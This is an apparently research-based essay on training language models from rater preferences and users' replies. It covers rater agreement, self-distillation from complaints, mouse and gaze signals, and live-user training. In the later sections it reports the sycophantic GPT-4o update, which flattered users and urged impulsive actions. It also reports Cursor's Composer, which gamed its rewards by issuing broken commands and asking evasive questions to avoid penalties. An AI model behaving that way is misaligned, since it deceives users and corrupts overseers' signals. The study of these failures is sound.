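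Raters give reasons about as often as parents do. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 44% of the labels come with a written reason, while the mothers in Dahl's study gave one in 41% of situations. However, the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't use these reasons. If a rater writes that an answer was too blunt for somebody in mourning, the reward model is trained only on the fact that the rater preferred another answer.

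Because raters judge nearly every pair, developers avoid much of the trouble that silence causes for robots. But raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they wanted answers to reflect. The values reflected in answers from the 21 language models tested varied much less. In sets of four answers from one model, an answer reflecting traditional values appeared only 15% of the time on average. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. People also correct a robot only for what it does, but they can ask for something it never proposed, such as putting the cup on the draining board.

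A model can't ask a rater what a label meant. In OpenAI's project, the contractors could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, so any clarification came from the designers. Labels may even teach a model not to ask. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 percentage points more often. Perhaps raters see a question as a delay because a wrong guess wouldn't affect them.

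### How often raters agree

In early studies, two raters comparing the same pair of outputs agreed about three-quarters of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Recent figures look better, partly because developers select the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters, with three to five raters for each. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they kept only the three closest ratings for each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. If five raters scored a pair of answers −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, on a scale from −3 (the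 first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the procedure would keep 2, 2 and 3, which agree closely, although two of the five raters preferred the first answer. In *TaP* (2025), raw agreement between human raters, a simpler measure, was close to 80% on 300 samples, not far above the figures from 2022.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In the study of personalised answers, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Someone with a fixed preference who reports it correctly 80% of the time would match their own earlier answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such people with identical preferences would also agree with each other 68% of the time. Much of the disagreement between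 raters may therefore come from raters' own inconsistency rather than from different values. Ten people are too few to settle this, and some participants may have changed their judgment to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater scored two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor, which differed in wording, at 100 and 0 for harm. A bystander with no real opinion can keep quiet, but raters are paid to answer.

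Averaging may not remove these errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement too permissive. The scale could explain part of this, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

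High agreement isn't always a good sign, either. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence about something, and raters who have a right to decide because they represent the public. Agreement is a sensible test for raters who apply the designers' standards, as OpenAI's contractors did, but a bad one for a survey of what a community accepts, because the community may be divided. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or differing values. Dropping contested pairs would then remove the norms people disagree about, and the model couldn't learn that they disagree.

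### What raters reward

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, a bias that researchers have found in many datasets. Movva and colleagues looked for other biases in seven datasets. They identified how paired answers typically differ, then estimated how much each difference changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often, and refusals won 31 points less often. Voters often chose toxic content over a refusal. Reddit users liked informal language and jokes, while raters in HH-RLHF and in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, disliked them. A developer who mixes such datasets may be training the model on contradictory preferences. These findings are correlations, and headings may win partly because better organised answers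 tend to have them, but a reward model will learn to favour headings either way.

Because preference pairs are stored, developers can look for biases that raters share and correct them. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples from LMArena, the resulting model scored 37% better on a safety test with no loss in general performance. A robot could also log the corrections it receives, but developers could not easily recreate the situation, such as a kitchen at the moment someone objected, for a second person to judge.

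Labels are also cheap. The participants who compared personalised answers earned 14 dollars an hour, or less than a dollar a judgement, including the time they spent setting up their profiles. Developers can also choose who provides the labels. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Corrections at home, by contrast, come disproportionately from whoever is around most or complains most. But a machine can't learn where one family keeps its cups from even a perfectly balanced sample of five countries.

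### Is a preference a norm?

Preference labels record which answer people chose, and people can like something that a norm forbids. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Counting their answers is a reasonable way to measure what users would enjoy, but not to decide whether the model ought to generate the stories, because copyright holders have a claim too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the holders might deserve a veto, however many users are in favour. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that models of preference capture what people choose but not why, so they fail to separate taste from norms, like the reward functions that Malle and colleagues criticised.

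Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede, however, that raters seldom report what they personally want. Developers ask raters how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, and raters judge it as an assistant's answer. In practice, the method already teaches models the norms of a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to treat preferences as the goal of training, when they are only evidence about those norms. They want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate the standards for its role. They also warn that judgements made in one context may not hold in another, much as a rule for one table may not hold for the shelf.

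What preference labels reveal about norms depends heavily on how the question is worded. Coyne contrasts asking raters which output they prefer with asking whether most people would find an output offensive. Only the second question is about a community's standard. In a 2022 DeepMind project, raters judged whether answers broke stated rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", which is closer still to enforcing a norm. OpenAI told contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear by whose standards. Coyne suspects that instructions like these lead raters to answer different questions, which may partly explain why they disagree.

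*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how much room people gave to personal preference in their own behaviour with how much they thought was socially appropriate. The gap was modest overall. Participants in Brazil and India allowed themselves more room than they thought the norm did, while those in the United States and South Africa allowed themselves less. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average, a developer who needs to get one norm right in one country can't rely much on the overall figure.

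Pattison defends preference-based training on different grounds. Critics call it normatively thin because it starts from no settled principles. He replies that people can reduce injustice without first describing a perfectly just society, and that developers can likewise compare answers, remove the worst harms and revise the model as they go. In the published version of his article, he treats the lack of fixed principles as a strength because it suits a world in which people disagree. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete theory of justice before training starts, but a weaker one to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because repeatedly revising a model towards what users enjoy would not lead it to respect copyright.

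The Bradley-Terry formula also has no line between acceptable and unacceptable, which a prohibition needs. Only differences in reward affect its probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If a rater compares two insulting answers and picks the milder one, the reward model learns that it is better, but not that both are unacceptable. A bystander who says "not there" can reject an action without comparing it with anything. Including a refusal among the answers helps, because if raters prefer it to everything else, the other answers were probably unacceptable. Developers could also let raters reject both answers. The HelpSteer3 raters could choose "Neither response is valid", but Wang and colleagues removed every comparison in which any rater did so.

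## How language models learn from users' replies

Unlike a rater who has to choose between two answers, a user of a language model can reject an answer outright and explain what was wrong with it. Of all the text developers could train on, these replies are the closest to everyday correction. Most users are untrained teachers, and they respond right after reading an answer they wanted for some purpose.

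In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted feedback in users' replies into praise and four kinds of complaint. A user may complain by rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer was wrong, explaining how to fix it, or asking for something that was missing. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Many complaints are indirect. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot was inadequate.

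A model can often act on such a remark within the conversation, because it reads the earlier messages before each answer. But it doesn't keep the correction after the conversation ends, so the next user gets a plot with no label. Developers can make the correction last by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

### Rereading the answer in the light of the complaint

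*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can learn from users' replies through self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

The method goes back through the model's answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token it calculates two probabilities. One is the probability the model gives the token after reading only the conversation up to that point. The other is the probability it gives when the prompt also contains the complaint, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. The training signal is the logarithm of their ratio:

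*A* = log [*P*(token | conversation, complaint, earlier tokens) ÷ *P*(token | conversation, earlier tokens)]

In an invented example, the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.84, a log-ratio of about +0.05, and lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.03, a log-ratio of about −3. Training makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more likely and tokens with a negative log-ratio less likely, so the model mostly learns to stop after "YES". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

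Over many exchanges, this moves the model towards the answers it would have given if it had known the complaints in advance. Nobody has to score the answers or write better ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the method maximises the reward function users have in mind, which is desirable only where users want what the model ought to do.

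The method works well when replies contain no feedback. When a user received a draft email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios were close to zero throughout, so the model would have learned almost nothing. Sometimes a change of topic produced slightly positive ratios, which treats the change as mild approval. This may be wrong, because a user may also change the topic after giving up on the email.

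### Training on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on conversations from WildChat, a collection in which people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They mainly used a subset of about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Some 6,000 contained no second message from the user, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 exchanges. The table shows scores for two sizes of the open model Qwen3, including a run in which the larger one learned from 14,000 conversations picked at random:

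| Test | Qwen3-8B, before | After, selected chats | After, random chats | Qwen3-4B, before | After, selected chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
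| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved a little on everything when it learned from the selected conversations. The smaller one improved far more on open-ended requests but got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is less stable when a model is worse at interpreting replies, which is plausible because the method uses the same model as teacher and learner.

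Training Qwen3-4B simply to reproduce the GPT models' answers lowered its score on open-ended requests from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating those answers doesn't explain the gains. The replies taught the models mostly how to be more useful assistants, and none of these tests measures whether a model has picked up a community's norm.

### How much a complaint is worth

Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a year earlier. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version the model saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on the new answers.

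Using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short, two-part questions, but hurt in all four on a test of longer and more complex requests. In the worst case, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 after training on answers that took account of the complaints, against 51.7 after training on answers that ignored them. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that the harder requests were already clear, and a model trained to satisfy unspoken wishes may pay less attention to what the user has asked for.

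Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges. Researchers usually have a language model decide which of two answers is better, and it may overlook the very fault that the user noticed. To test this, they had a large and a small model revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without sight of the complaint:

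| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved, model had not seen it | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved, model had seen it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision that resolved the complaint, when the other did not | 34% | 54% |

The first two rows partly reflect how the test works, since a model that has been shown a complaint is bound to be better at addressing it. A language model also judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human judge (kappa = 0.24).

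A second experiment gives better evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for instance by cutting a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Here the automatic verdicts agreed well with human ones (0.81). Simulated feedback that explained the fix raised the share of repaired errors from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 to 10 percentage points. Judges did worse on errors they could not have repaired unaided. One model picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error alone, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

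This makes a strong case that users notice things models miss, but it only partly answers Liu and colleagues. Even when the judge in their study could read the complaint, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in view only 48% of the time, which is hard to explain by an overlooked fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also began by discarding more than half of the real complaints because those would not apply to other users, and they revised answers without training any model. Both groups could be right, because a complaint may identify a real fault in one answer and still be a bad lesson for answering everyone else.

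Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each reply into parts and classify each one. A part is a fix if every fully satisfactory answer to the original request would have to meet it, such as the correction of a factual error, and a refinement if a good answer could do without it, such as a wish for a kitchen analogy. The model learns nothing from parts that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrelated, such as a sudden request for a poem.

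Fixes and refinements are then used to train two separate small add-ons to the model's weights. The first learns the fixes through self-distillation and applies them by default. The second takes the request and the draft answer as input, and either leaves the draft unchanged or specifies what to add. On a benchmark with simulated users, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 without training, 49.6 after self-distillation from whole replies, and 55.9 with this method. Training a single add-on on both fixes and refinements lowered another model's average from 53.2 to 51.1, so some of the gain came from keeping them separate.

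Simulated users, however, give better feedback than real ones. Li and colleagues found that 97% of simulated users' first pieces of feedback were relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with about 50% of real users'. With feedback from real users, the second model's win rate against the original answers rose by only about one percentage point.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Most users never say what they think of an answer, and only 1 to 3% click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. The researchers tried to learn from what people do while reading. Paid participants asked language models about topics of their choice and often saw two answers side by side. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where each person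 was looking.

People tended to read further into answers they liked. A reward model given only the text was 55% accurate at predicting which of two answers a participant preferred, barely better than chance. One that used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The mouse data mattered more, since accuracy fell to 61% without it but only to 63% without the gaze data. This is convenient for developers because websites can record mouse movements without a camera.

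Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models. A model judge scored their answers out of ten. The average gain was 0.12 points with the text-only reward model and 0.35 with mouse data added. Adding gaze as well reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is imprecise.

An accuracy of 64% is useful over millions of conversations but is weak evidence about any single one. Mouse movements also reveal less than a frown, since someone may read a rude answer to the end because it is rude, and their mouse movements don't show that they think it broke a norm. People usually mean the offender to see their frown, but they may not know that a company is recording their mouse. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage companies to track users without consent.

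### The GPT-4o update

Signals of approval can teach a model to please people instead of helping them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

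OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen without anyone wanting flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If they count one and a half times as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

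The checks before release had a similar weakness, because they relied partly on users' approval, which is a poor way to detect whether a model has learned to please users. The users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

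OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it describes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. The thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Research suggests that the problem isn't limited to one button. People sometimes prefer a persuasive answer that agrees with them to an accurate one, so training for approval can reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that the preference data is to blame. A *Nature* paper cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic,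 so a model might become sycophantic even if its developer doesn't train it on clicks.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would block a release over bad behaviour even when trials with users looked good. By October 2026 it was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus.

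### Training on live users

Other developers have moved further towards learning from users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes software. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

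Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Had the rewards stayed the same, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

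Raters in one early dataset had favoured answers that skipped the clarifying question, whereas the training here produced too many questions. A model should decide whether to ask based on whether the request is unclear, but the reward did not depend on this in either case. People teaching a new colleague can usually tell a sensible question from an evasive one, and they respond differently to each.

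Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done, and that each trick a model tries works like a bug report. This is a fair point about software, where bad code tends to fail eventually and its owner removes it. It applies much less to advice about a quarrel or a business plan, where a flattered user has no failing program to reveal the problem and may be grateful for weeks. Whether users keep a code edit is also a better signal than whether they sounded pleased, because it depends partly on how well the edit worked.

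### Who replies and who stays silent

The few people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 1,000 people receive a gushing answer. 400 love it, and 5% of them click thumbs-up, while 600 find it mildly annoying, and 1% of them click thumbs-down. The developer sees 20 approvals and six disapprovals, an approval rate of 77% for an answer that most people disliked. More clicks from the same kinds of people would make the developer more confident in this misleading figure. Written replies have a similar bias, because both satisfied users and those who have given up can leave without replying. To correct for this, a developer would need to know how often each kind of person stays silent, as with a robot's silent owner.

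The people who do reply may also want the model to break a norm. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. They read the conversations and saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from LMArena, some users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. In WildChat, where more people were doing everyday work, the prompts behind praised answers had the highest average quality. What a model learns from praise can therefore depend on who uses the service.

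Users' replies are noisy, but a deeper difference from everyday correction is that the only person who can object in a private chat is the one who made the request. In everyday life, those who enforce a norm are often the people a violation harms, or bystanders with no stake in it. When a child hits a sibling, the sibling cries and a parent steps in. When someone jumps a queue, the people behind object. If a user asks a model for a cruel message to a colleague and thanks it for writing a good one, training on replies alone would count that as a success, because the colleague never gets to reply to the model.

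Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles for interpreting the user's reply to the prompt that contains it. The user's thanks for the cruel message might then reinforce nothing in the model's answer. They have not tested this, and it would bring back written principles as a substitute for bystanders, who are present in other settings but absent here.

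### One user's correction and everyone else

Unlike a correction at home, which affects one household, a correction that changes the weights of a shared model affects everyone who uses it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If the first recipe contained bacon, self-distillation would lower the probability of "bacon" for every user. One conversation would have a tiny effect, but thousands of such replies could shift everybody's recipes away from bacon, because vegans have a reason to write back and people who were happy with the bacon rarely do.

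By two different measures, most of what users say about an answer should not become a rule for everyone, though the estimated share that should depends on the definition. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real complaints, and it marked 47.9% as ones that should apply to all future users with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. Li and colleagues split replies into parts and classed 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable. Fixes make up about 31% of the usable parts.

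Developers could instead update the model separately for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users, one of whom preferred casual, concise answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. However, the same language model played the user and judged the answers, and real people are less clear about what they want.

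Personal updates suit tastes such as brevity, because they affect only one user. They are riskier when that user wants to hear that a bad plan is good. In a shared model, other people's replies may counteract this pressure, but a personal model has only one teacher, whose brief corrections can gradually train it to agree with everything.

Norms fall between these two kinds of update because they belong to a community. A model should follow a hospital's way of addressing patients when it works with any member of staff, including those who dislike it, but not when it works for a bank. The second add-on designed by Li and colleagues doesn't make this distinction, because it considers only the request and the draft, not who is asking or where. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average. This is closer to how norms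 work, since colleagues would share a version and could object to one another's corrections. The developer would still have to decide how many colleagues must make the same correction before it becomes the organisation's rule, and whether a new employee's complaint counts as much as a manager's.
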